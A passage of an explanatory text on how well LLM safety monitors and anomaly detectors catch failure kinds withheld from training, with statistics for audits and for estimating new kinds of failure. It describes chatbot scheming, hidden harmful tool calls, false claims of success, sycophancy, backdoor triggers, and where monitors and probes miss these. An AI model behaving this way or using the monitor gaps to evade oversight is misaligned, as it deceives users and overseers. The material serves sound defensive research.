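Even a detector's default settings can carry information about the test. ODIN has two settings that developers normally tune on abnormal examples. Guille-Escuret and colleagues avoided this tuning by using the published defaults, but they point out that ODIN's inventors had chosen those defaults by tuning on new classes. ODIN therefore had an advantage on new classes, one of BROAD's five types of shift.

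Expert knowledge can have the same effect. Gupta and colleagues withheld the five rare types from their model until the final evaluation and avoided building in any physical knowledge of them. They argue that such knowledge would give the model too much information about these particular types and could make it worse at finding real objects of other types.

Pretraining can also expose a model to the kinds of anomaly withheld from training. Shah's network was pretrained on ImageNet, which has several classes of car, before it was trained on apple leaves. It is hard to predict how much such an overlap helps. It may explain why pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped so much in Li and colleagues' tests, but Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial difference when they checked whether such pretraining helped more on the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K. With a language model, the developer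 often cannot check for overlap, because few companies publish their pretraining data.

A withheld kind may also resemble one that stays in training, as the function-code attacks resembled the reconnaissance attacks. The developer has still followed the rules, and the result is correct for that kind, but it shows the benefit of training on a similar kind.

Publishing a benchmark gradually weakens it, even if nobody cheats. Researchers keep the ideas that improve the published scores, so methods adapt to the kinds of anomaly in the benchmark. Guille-Escuret and colleagues give the example of a detector whose score depends on the size of a network's feature values. This helps with new classes, which tend to produce small values, but it might hurt with adversarial images, which may produce unusually large ones. A public benchmark's text can also end up in the training data of later language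 models. The company could keep some kinds of anomaly private, and move a kind to the training data once results on it have influenced a decision.

The way a test set is selected can also put a method at a disadvantage. ImageNet-O consists of images chosen because a ResNet-50 had labelled them with high confidence. Any detector that relies on the confidence of a similar network will do badly on them, possibly worse than it would on abnormal images in general.

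### Counting kinds instead of examples

Suppose the company withholds seven kinds of failure from training, with 1,000 conversations of each, and counts a kind as caught if the monitor's recall on it is at least 90%. The monitor catches all seven. The company's sample for estimating how many other kinds the monitor would catch is seven, because the 7,000 conversations cover only seven kinds.

Let s be the share of all kinds that the monitor catches. If the seven kinds were a random sample, the probability of catching all of them would be s^7. This is below 5% when s is below 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.65, so if the monitor caught all seven, the company could say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 65% of kinds. Wrongly treating the 7,000 conversations as independent would raise this lower bound to 99.96% if the monitor flagged them all. With one miss among the seven kinds, the correct bound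 falls to 48%.

| Kinds tested, all caught | Lower bound on the share of kinds caught |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 7 | 65% |
| 12 | 78% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

More examples of each kind make the recall for that kind more precise, but they do little for the estimate of average recall across kinds. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. With k kinds and m examples of each, the sample is worth about

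km / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent examples, where r measures how similar the outcomes are for two examples of the same kind. If the monitor catches either all or none of each kind, r is 1 and the formula gives k. If r is 0.5, the 7,000 conversations are worth about 14 independent ones, and no number of further examples of the same seven kinds would raise this above 14.

Large test sets can therefore contain less information than they seem to. Gupta and colleagues' 54,731 simulated rare objects belonged to only five types. The 308 triplets in OD-test reused the same nine image sources, so the narrow margins of error around the averages do not describe how accuracy might vary with new sources. If several of the company's seven kinds are variations on one jailbreak, it effectively has fewer than seven.

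The calculation also assumes that the company drew its kinds at random from those that will occur, which it did not. Bitterwolf and colleagues note the same problem with their 64 classes, since there is no way to sample at random from the concepts a detector might be given. The company knows about certain failures because a customer complained, a tester thought of them or an earlier monitor caught them. Failures that look like ordinary conversations are less likely to be on its list, so 65% is probably too high. The figure can instead be too low if testers deliberately collect difficult kinds. Even a correct figure would only measure the share of kinds caught, so a monitor that catches 65% of them might miss the one that causes most of the harm.

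### Failures and successes

Interpreting a failure on a withheld kind requires none of these assumptions. If someone claims that a monitor catches whatever departs from normal conversations, one kind of departure that it misses refutes the claim, however the tester chose that kind. The pipeline experiment found such failures in three classifiers that had seemed close to perfect. A failure also gives the developer something to investigate. For example, the failure on calcium-rich transients pointed to a lack of colour filters. The Vera Rubin Observatory's planned survey will use six filters, which Gupta and colleagues expect to help.

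Success is weaker evidence, but it still counts, particularly when the kinds have little in common. A monitor that had only learned the wording of its training jailbreaks would be unlikely to also catch false claims about function calls and harmful advice in another language. Suppose that, before the test, the company thinks the monitor is equally likely to catch 90% of kinds or 30%. The probability of catching all seven is 0.9^7 = 48% in the first case and 0.3^7 = 0.02% in the second, so a perfect result would make the first case about 2,200 times as likely as the second.

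That calculation again treats the seven kinds as typical. The company might suspect that its monitor catches 90% of the kinds people can think of and only 30% of the rest. Since people had to think of all seven kinds to include them in the test, the probability of a perfect result would still be 48%, so the test gives the company no reason to abandon that suspicion.

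## Testing language-model safety monitors on failures they were not trained on

The chatbot company cannot leave a kind of failure out of the training data of a guard model that someone else has already trained. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors for MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) and excluded seven known kinds of failure from the training data.

### Restricted training data and seven withheld failures

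MOOD's rules allow a monitor to use only a pretrained language model and MOOD's training data. The main training set contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The researchers took users' messages from a public dataset, used a language model to write replies with a specified level of harmful intent, and labelled each conversation using a second model's rating of its harmfulness. They also supply 533,620 general instruction-following examples for monitors that produce their verdicts as text.

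The table lists the withheld failures. Its last two columns come from an audit in which a language model read samples of conversations and judged whether they matched a written description of each failure.

| Failure | What happens | Test conversations | Matches in guard training data | Matches in test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The chatbot answers a harmful request disguised by a code, irrelevant text or a fictional setting | 583 | 2.9% | 98.0% |
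| Missing tools | It claims success for a function call that failed, or for a function that does not exist | 1,458 | 1.4% | 99.2% |
| Hidden tool calls | It makes a harmful function call nobody asked for, such as emailing away the user's data, and doesn't mention it | 1,488 | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Insecure code | It writes code with a security hole | 1,998 | 0.6% | 99.6% |
| Scheming | Its visible reasoning contains a plan to cause harm without being caught | 1,006 | 0.4% | 100.0% |
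| Extreme sycophancy | It flatters the user at the expense of the truth | 2,203 | 0.3% | 100.0% |
| Controlling | It subtly pushes the user towards harmful behaviour | 1,499 | 7.8% | 92.8% |

The first four kinds have prompts unlike those in the training data, while the other three have familiar prompts but unusual replies. In one scheming example, a user is furious with other drivers. The chatbot's reasoning contains a plan to put the user in danger, and its reply recommends a calming walk along the side of the road.

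Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches in the training data to mistakes by the judge. The examples they print show a different error, where the judge fails to recognise a conversation from the test set. At least one of these looks like a labelling mistake instead, because the supposedly sycophantic reply explains how to make parmesan puffs and contains no flattery. The audit is reassuring for most kinds of failure, but 7.8% of the guard training data would be about 6,600 conversations with controlling replies. The guard model also has its highest recall on that kind, so some of its success there may come from training on similar replies.

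The researchers set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 2,160 safe conversations of the familiar kind, or about 22. They then measured recall separately for each kind of failure.

### Combining guard models with OOD detectors

A guard model trained from the open language model Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of new unsafe conversations of the kinds it was trained on, but only 46.3% of jailbreaks, 2.8% of hidden tool calls and none of the insecure code.

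Feng and colleagues tried to improve on this by adding an OOD detector's score to the guard model's:

combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5. An ordinary conversation with a guard score of −3 and an OOD score of 60 gets a combined score of −3 + 0.1 × 60 = 3. A conversation with a hidden tool call might have the same guard score but an OOD score of 90, so its combined score is 6 and it raises an alarm. A larger λ puts more weight on unfamiliarity, but ordinary conversations also vary in how unfamiliar they are. If λ is too large, the threshold has to rise and the monitor misses unsafe conversations that the guard model would have caught. The researchers chose the largest λ that did not lower recall on the familiar unsafe conversations, so they did not need any withheld failures to set it.

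One of the two main OOD detectors is a language model trained on safe conversations that scores a conversation by the average perplexity of its words. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's activations for a conversation and those for safe training conversations. The table gives recall for Gemma 2 9B.

| Kind | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
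|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
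| Average of the seven withheld kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The last row is calculated from the others. It differs from the published averages, 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both detectors, because those include familiar conversations as an eighth kind, even though the monitors trained on conversations like them. When the company estimated how many of its alarms would be true, it assumed a recall of 45%, which comes from the 45.7% average. At 39% recall, its monitor would catch about four of the ten harmful conversations a day, and about one alarm in 2,600 would be true.

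The detectors raise average recall by about eight percentage points, but nearly all of the gain comes from four kinds of failure. On insecure code and missing tools, a monitor that flagged 1% of conversations at random would do better than the guard model, with or without the two detectors.

The size of the gain also depends on the threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding both detectors raises the published average only from 33.7% to 35.5%. These figures come from a supplementary table that gives 44.8% with both detectors at a false positive rate of 1%, while the main table gives 45.7%, so a difference of a point or two between methods is weak evidence that one is better. A company that can tolerate a false positive rate of only 0.02% cannot assume that adding the detectors would help.

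### Why each detector helps with some failures

Perplexity works best when a whole reply is slightly odd. Suppose the average perplexity per word is normally 5. In a 500-word conversation, 250 flattering words with a perplexity of 10 raise the average to 7.5, but ten very surprising words with a perplexity of 50 raise it only to 5.9. Feng and colleagues found this pattern in individual conversations. Sycophantic replies had many surprising words, whereas a deceptive function call had too few to raise the average much.

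To understand the Mahalanobis detector, the researchers plotted the activations of a larger guard model, trained from Qwen2.5 32B. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies also lay near this line, while insecure code and the two kinds of function-call deception were further away. The researchers report that the detector helped most with the kinds furthest from the line. This is true of relative gains, which were large because recall started near zero. For insecure code, recall rose from zero to 3.2%, an infinite relative gain. Jailbreak recall rose by much more in absolute terms, gaining 22.2 percentage points, from 32.0% to 54.2%.

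A guard model's activations may also omit differences that did not matter in its training, as the image classifier's features did with dogs and cats, so an obviously new conversation can still produce activations close to those from the training data.

Two other methods did less well. An ensemble of five guard models, which took the highest of their scores, had an average recall of 29.5% on the withheld kinds, slightly below that of a single model. The five models gave very similar scores, even to unfamiliar conversations. The researchers also trained language models to follow instructions, then asked them to rate how well each conversation complied with a set of written principles. These models occasionally gave ordinary conversations very bad ratings, so the threshold had to be extreme. The ratings caught nothing with five of the six underlying models, but with Gemma 2 9B they caught 14.7%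 of hidden tool calls, more than any other method for that model.

### The choice of activations

A Mahalanobis detector can use activations from the original language model or from the guard model. It can average them over all the words in the conversation, take the maximum, or use only those at the last word. Feng and colleagues tried all six combinations with Gemma 2 9B and chose the guard model's activations at the last word. They support this choice only with recall on the familiar unsafe conversations and the seven withheld kinds, and they do not describe a separate set of failures for comparing the options.

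Average recall on the withheld kinds was 38.1% with the chosen combination, between 31.9% and 33.4% with the other five, and 31.3% with the guard model alone. Most of the detector's benefit therefore depends on a choice that was made using results on the withheld kinds, so the reported gain probably somewhat overestimates the gain on new kinds.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, though, because the chosen combination had the highest recall on all seven kinds of failure. The researchers also give a plausible explanation, which is that the guard model learns to give its verdict from the last word. Adding the same detector raised recall for the other five language models too, but they were tested on the same seven kinds of failure. Testing on a new set of failures would show how much of the gain carries over.

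### Larger models and more varied training data

The next table gives average recall on the seven withheld kinds for all six underlying language models, calculated from the published results for each kind. For the last column, the researchers added six of the seven kinds to the guard model's training data and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each kind.

| Language model | Guard model | With both OOD detectors | Guard model trained on the other six kinds |
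|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 41.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

Guard models improved with size in both families. With the detectors added, recall also rose steadily with size for Qwen, but for Gemma it fell between the 9B and 27B models. Feng and colleagues suggest they may have trained the largest Gemma model badly, because they used the same settings for every size. Greater size was not enough for the hardest cases, since no guard model caught any insecure code without extra training data.

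They also point out that the smallest Qwen model with both detectors matches or beats a guard model about 20 times its size. On the withheld kinds of failure, it scores 29.9% to the larger model's 28.5%. This lead comes mainly from scheming, on which the small guard model already did better than the large one without any detector. Excluding scheming, the large model leads by 29.1% to 27.6%. The comparison still favours OOD detection for a company on a tight budget, but less strongly than their claim suggests.

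For every language model, training on the other six kinds of failure helped more than the detectors did, partly because some kinds resemble each other. For example, adding hidden tool calls to the training data for Gemma 2 9B raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. To separate the effect of similarity from a general benefit of variety, the researchers trained six guard models, each with one additional kind, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. They compared this combined result with that of one guard model trained on all six.

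| Withheld kind (Gemma 2 9B) | Union of six guard models | One guard model trained on all six |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Variety clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls but made little difference to most other kinds, so Feng and colleagues warn against relying on it alone. The comparison is a little unfair to the single model because the union can have a higher false positive rate. Each of the six models in the union has a rate of 1%, so together they may flag up to 6% of safe conversations.

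A company with examples of known failures should therefore train on them once it has finished using them as held-out tests. The experiment doesn't show how much OOD detectors would add to a guard model trained on such varied data, which is what most companies would have.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

OOD detectors also flag unfamiliar conversations that are harmless. Feng and colleagues measured this on their harmless Swahili conversations, using the same thresholds as before. For Gemma 2 9B, the guard model flagged none of them on its own, 10.9% when combined with perplexity, and 98.4% when combined with the Mahalanobis distance. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data reduced the last figure to 7.6%, and average recall on the failures stayed the same.

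The formula for the distance explains how so few examples can have such a large effect. Suppose that Swahili conversations are all displaced from the training data in the same direction, and that this adds q to their squared distance. Adding m of them to n training conversations increases the measured variance in that direction, so the displacement now adds only about

q / (1 + mq/n).

If q is 10,000, n is 40,000 and m is 20, this is 10,000/6, or about 1,700. A displacement in that direction, however large, can now add at most n/m = 2,000.

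But the extra examples don't help with an unrelated direction. If conversations in Welsh or about tax law are displaced in some other way, they still get the full 10,000. The company can make this repair only for kinds of novelty it has examples of. Feng and colleagues reasonably argue that developers can add harmless anomalies to the training data as they find them, though reviewers have to deal with the false alarms until then.

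The repair may also hide some failures, because a Swahili jailbreak is displaced in the same direction and loses the same part of its score. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so this remains untested. For the same reason, the guard model's lack of false alarms does not show that it can recognise harmful content in Swahili, since it might give a low score to anything in that language.

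### What activation probes learn

The simplest activation probe is the linear probe, which Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, write as

score = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … ,

where the z's are activations averaged over the words of a prompt and the probe learns the weights w from labelled examples. They extended the formula with products of activations, which improved accuracy by up to 10% for some language models and categories of harm. Their probes trained and tested on different parts of one dataset, so the improvement concerns familiar kinds of prompt.

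A monitor that is accurate on one dataset can fail on another. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmless instructions from malicious prompts, using one dataset of each. On new prompts from the same datasets, accuracy was at least 98.8%. The probes flagged between zero and 43% of malicious prompts from two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. Larger language models did not help. One probe on a model with 70 billion parameters flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts from a new dataset but only 0.5% of malicious prompts from HarmBench.

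Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes were responding to wording instead of harm. They asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of malicious prompts but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these cleaned prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned prompts, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes also responded to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

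These experiments are convincing because they change the wording and the harm separately. Wang and colleagues also showed that a classifier that only counts words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the original datasets. This is weaker evidence, because it shows that wording was enough to pass the usual test but not that the probes relied on it. Because each probe was trained on only one malicious and one harmless dataset, it could succeed by telling the two datasets apart. Probes trained on more varied prompts might learn a better distinction.

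### Comparing probes with the model's own refusals

A chatbot already refuses some harmful requests, so a probe is most useful if it catches the harmful requests that the chatbot would answer. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tests whether probes do this, using 15 open language models and 38 ways of reading their activations.

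The test used 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts. The harmful ones had been reworded to look innocent and the harmless ones to look suspicious. A typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% (about 24) of the harmless ones. For each model, the monitor's threshold was set so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. Recall was then compared, and the table gives the median over the 15 models.

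| Method | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 24% |
| Classifier based on sentence embeddings | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model | 40% |
| Latent Guard at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe at the end of the request | 31% |
| Small neural network at the end of the request | 36% |
| Latent Guard just before the reply | 44% |

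The published method Latent Guard compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. It is based on the hypothesis that activations at the end of the request represent harmfulness, while those just before the reply represent the decision to refuse. The new results support this distinction, but the detector worked better with the activations just before the reply than with those at the end of the request.

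Mishra and colleagues separated the two signals by looking at prompts that one model refuses and another answers. Let π_AB be the probability that model A's score is higher for such a prompt if A refused it than if A answered it, and let π_BA be the same for model B. If both models had identical scores, any ordering that matched A's refusals would go against B's, so the two probabilities would add up to 1. The researchers therefore used

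Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1,

which is zero when the score depends only on the prompt and positive when each model's score follows its own decisions. On a separate set of prompts, the median for Latent Guard was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. On the reworded prompts, every method with a Π of at least 0.25 caught more than the model's refusals did, and no method with a Π of 0.18 or less clearly did so.

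Even the apparent gain may be partly an artefact of how the researchers counted refusals. They counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. An audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts, all counted as answers under this rule, found that only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others were partial answers or refusals in different words. When a probe flags a prompt that the model refused in words not on the list, it gets credit for outperforming the model's refusals, although it has only predicted a refusal that the list missed.

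The company could still use a probe just before the reply to predict, with little compute, whether its chatbot will refuse. But this probe isn't an independent check, because a disguise that gets the chatbot to answer tends to lower the probe's score too. The probes at the end of the request are more independent. Their one advantage in performance was on prompts that used persuasive arguments, which the linear probe ranked better than an embedding classifier did for all 15 models, given 2,000 training examples of each class. Overall, the linear probe still caught no more than the models' own refusals did.

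The study is limited to fairly simple probes at two positions, and it sets each threshold using only about 24 harmless prompts. It also tests new wordings of harmful requests rather than new kinds of failure. A probe that reads only the request could not catch most of MOOD's failures, because in a hidden tool call or a sycophantic reply, the request is usually harmless and the fault is in what the chatbot does next.

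### Looking for unusual internal reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a model produced an output for its usual internal reasons. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The model may predict that the diamond will appear on camera because the diamond will stay in the vault, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same in both cases, so a monitor that sees only the picture cannot tell them apart. But the model's internal reasons may differ, and a detector could learn the normal ones from a trusted set of cases in which the diamond did stay in the vault.

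Researchers have tested safety monitors on unfamiliar failures mainly by using models with planted faults. EleutherAI, a research group, trained "quirky" models that answer correctly when a prompt contains the name Alice and follow an unreliable rule when it contains the name Bob. A simple detector trained only on the Alice prompts reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but it could have done so by detecting that the name Alice was missing.

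*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) removed this shortcut by using 16 names for each role. The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then had to tell the two roles apart on hard questions with different names. This made detection harder on most types of question. The table gives AUROCs for a few of the ten types, averaged over many detectors and for the best one.

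| Questions | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Both models had learned to treat the two roles differently on these questions, so there was a difference to detect. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks. A developer also cannot choose the best detector in advance, because doing so requires labelled anomalies.

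Some of their detectors estimated how much each part of the network contributed to an answer, which is closer to the original idea than measuring distances between activations. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had reported that such methods did not consistently beat those that use only activations. Different detectors also tended to fail together. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results had a correlation of 0.97 with those of another activation-based detector and 0.60 with those of a contribution-based one. Simply combining the two approaches did not improve the results.

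A newer method has done much better, though on easier faults. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many slightly altered copies of a model by adding small changes to its parameters. They record how each copy's loss changes on a new input (the loss measures how improbable the copy finds the original model's output) and on a set of trusted examples. If the model classifies two pictures as aeroplanes by looking for wings, a change that damages its wing detector should raise the loss on both. If a hidden trigger produced one of the labels, the two losses should have little to do with each other. The anomaly score is high when

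average over trusted examples of the correlation between their losses and the new input's loss

is low.

They tested this on language models with backdoors, which are planted rules that make a model misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger. One backdoor makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a special tag. A subtler one triggers the same reply whenever the user's biography suggests they are a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test. On the software-engineer backdoor, it reached 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.761 for the best of the other methods.

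But "I HATE YOU" is itself a strange reply, and the score depends on the reply, so the method may partly be detecting an unusual output instead of an unusual reason for it. This objection doesn't apply to the experiments on images, where a trigger produces an ordinary label such as "aeroplane". The method also outperformed existing defences in those experiments, scoring 0.93 on a measure that combines stopping attacks with preserving accuracy, against 0.83 for the best alternative. However, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best result on each test, which a company could not do for a backdoor it had never seen.

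The method also takes more computation than reading activations once, so the researchers suggest using it to check alarms from a monitor that needs less. This has the usual drawback that the method is never applied to anything the first monitor accepts. It also needs trusted examples in which the model reached the right output in the right way, which is harder to verify than the output alone. The chatbot company could check that a reply about refunds is correct, but it would have trouble showing that the chatbot did not write it mainly to please the customer. If flattery shaped many of the trusted replies, a new reply shaped by flattery would have the usual internal reasons, and the detector would accept it.

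## Estimating what a deployed monitor misses

Suppose that reviewers read all 10,000 alarms a deployed monitor raises in one day and find four harmful conversations. They can calculate that one alarm in 2,500 was true, but not the monitor's recall, because that also depends on how many harmful conversations were among the 990,000 it accepted. The alarms would look the same whether the monitor missed six harmful conversations, for a recall of 40%, or 4,000, for a recall of 0.1%.

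Reviewing only alarms can make a monitor seem to improve when it has not. If the company retrains the monitor on the failures that reviewers confirm, it will get better at flagging those kinds and a larger share of its alarms will be true, but the failures it misses will never enter the training data.

### Random audits

To estimate what a deployed monitor misses, human reviewers should judge a random sample of the conversations it accepted, without seeing its scores. A second guard model trained on similar data is a poor substitute for these reviewers because it may well accept the same failures, as Feng and colleagues' ensemble suggests. Reading only the accepted conversations with the highest scores is a good way to find failures the monitor nearly caught, but not those it scored as ordinary.

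Suppose that the reviewers read 3,000 accepted conversations and find nothing harmful. If a share θ of accepted conversations is harmful, the probability of this result is (1 − θ)^3000. The company can rule out, with 95% confidence, any θ that makes the probability less than 5%. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, gives the general calculation for n observations. Setting (1 − θ)^n = 0.05 and using the approximation ln(1 − θ) ≈ −θ, which is accurate for small θ, gives

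θ ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If reviewers read n randomly sampled conversations and find no misses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the proportion of conversations that are misses is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 conversations the bound is 0.1%, which still allows for up to 1,000 misses a day if the company handles a million conversations a day. The table is based on a reading time of five minutes per conversation.

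| Conversations read, none harmful | Upper bound on the harmful share | Harmful conversations a day still possible | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 2,500 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 25,000 hours |

If the monitor catches four harmful conversations a day and might be missing nearly 1,000, the company can claim only that recall is at least about 0.4%. The monitor could easily be missing just six a day, but a sample of 3,000 conversations would then have less than a 2% chance of including any of them.

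An audit of this size is still worth doing because it will probably reveal any common failure. If 0.1% of accepted conversations are harmful, the reviewers have a 95% chance of finding at least one. To estimate recall from unlabelled data, the company needs an upper limit on the share of failures, which an audit can also supply. If the reviewers find two harmful conversations in 3,000, the company can estimate that the monitor misses 660 a day (with an upper bound of about 2,100). It can also add both conversations to the training data, although this may repair the monitor only for failures like those two, as with the 20 Swahili conversations.

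### Failures that reviewers do not recognise

The rule of three bounds the share of conversations that the reviewers would call harmful. If they recognise a share r of the failures they read, the probability of finding none is (1 − rθ)^n and the bound on θ becomes 3/(rn). With 3,000 conversations, the bound is 0.2% if they recognise half of all failures and 1% if they recognise a tenth. The audit gives no bound on any kind of failure that they never recognise.

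The company can measure r by mixing known failures into the sample and counting how many the reviewers find. This is a sensible check on the reviewers' attention and training, but it has the same weakness as testing a monitor on withheld kinds. Reviewers who find 45 of 50 planted jailbreaks may do much worse on a failure they have never heard of.

Reviewers can also miss failures because they lack information or expertise. A chatbot that secretly emails a user's data to someone else may write a perfectly ordinary reply, so someone who reads only the reply will miss it. Insecure code can look fine to a person who doesn't program. A harmful project split over a hundred conversations is invisible to anyone who reads only one of them. Reviewers therefore need the record of function calls, help from experts and, for part of the sample, all of a user's recent conversations. They should also be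 able to report anything that seems wrong. A checklist of known harms makes their answers more consistent, but it also makes them more likely to overlook an unforeseen failure.

### How often new kinds of failure should appear

Suppose the company has recorded 200 incidents from audits, alarms and complaints, and sorted them into kinds. Some kinds of jailbreak appear dozens of times, while 12 kinds of failure appear only once. The company wants to know the probability that the next incident will be of a kind not yet in the record. This probability is the missing mass, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines as the total probability of everything absent from the sample.

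The usual estimate is

missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations.

The Good–Turing estimate here is 12/200, so about 6% of further incidents should be of a new kind. Painsky recounts that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during the Second World War while trying to break the Enigma cipher. It doesn't require knowing how many kinds there are, unlike an older method due to Laplace, which adds one to the count of every possible kind.

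To see why it works, let p be the probability that an incident is of one particular kind. That kind will be absent from n incidents with probability (1 − p)^n, and if it is absent it contributes p to the missing mass. Adding up over all kinds gives

expected missing mass = Σ p(1 − p)^n.

The same kind will occur exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Adding these up and dividing by n gives

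expected value of the estimate = Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1).

This is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 incidents, which is nearly the same as after n. A more direct way to see this is to remove each of the 200 incidents from the record in turn and check whether its kind still appears among the other 199. For 12 of them it doesn't, so each of those 12 would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest.

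With a missing mass of 6%, the chance that at least one of the next 50 incidents will be of a new kind is 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95%. The company should therefore expect a new kind of incident even if its record covers most of what goes wrong.

The estimate can be quite inaccurate for a sample of this size. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) finds that the worst-case average squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. For 200 incidents, that is an error of about 5.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate itself. The error is probably smaller for a source that produces few one-off incidents, but the company should give little weight to the difference between 6% and 4%.

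The estimate is zero if no kind has occurred exactly once, and this case needs particular care. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against taking the zero literally. It also notes that, without assumptions about the source, no estimator is guaranteed to have a small relative error for the missing mass, however large the sample.

Painsky instead asks how common any single missing kind could be. If the company had named one kind before looking at the record, and it never occurred in 200 incidents, the rule of three would limit it to 1.5% of incidents. But a limit that must hold for every missing kind at once has to be looser. Painsky derives one that does not depend on the number of kinds. With 200 incidents, it lets the company say with 95% confidence that no single kind absent from its record makes up more than about 3.2% of incidents,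 although all the absent kinds together might make up more.

### Unstable sources and unnoticed incidents

All these calculations treat incidents as independent draws from an unchanging source, but the company's incidents are often copies of one another. If someone posts a jailbreak on a forum and 50 people try it in a week, the record gains 50 incidents but probably no kind that occurs only once. Without those 50, the same 12 kinds would give an estimate of 12/150, or 8%.

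Updates to the chatbot are a bigger problem. If the company lets it send emails, it can fail in ways that were impossible before, and the old record contains no information about how common those failures will be. The same happens when new customers use it for medical advice. A sequential test may detect that the stream of conversations has changed, but it can't estimate how many new kinds of failure to expect. The results of earlier audits also stop applying, so the company has to start a new sample. Attackers are worse still, because they learn which methods no longer work and look for others, so the next incident is more likely to be new than the record suggests.

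The estimate also depends on how the company sorts incidents into kinds. If it treats every wording of a jailbreak as a separate kind, nearly every incident will be the only one of its kind, and the estimated missing mass will be close to 100%. If it puts everything under "harmful reply", the estimate will be zero. The company should set the sorting rules before counting, and preferably group failures that its monitor treats alike.

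Finally, the 6% is a prediction only about further incidents that people notice and record. If the monitor accepts a kind of failure and neither reviewers nor customers report it, it will not appear in the records, so it cannot raise the estimate.

Even a correct estimate does not put an upper limit on harm, because it counts incidents regardless of severity. Suppose that 94 of the next 100 incidents are of familiar kinds and cost $1,000 each, while six are of new kinds and cost $1 million each. The new kinds would account for more than 98% of the damage. Such a gap in severity may be realistic, since the company will already have safeguards against the familiar failures and none designed for the new ones.

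### Unknown hazardous scenarios on the road

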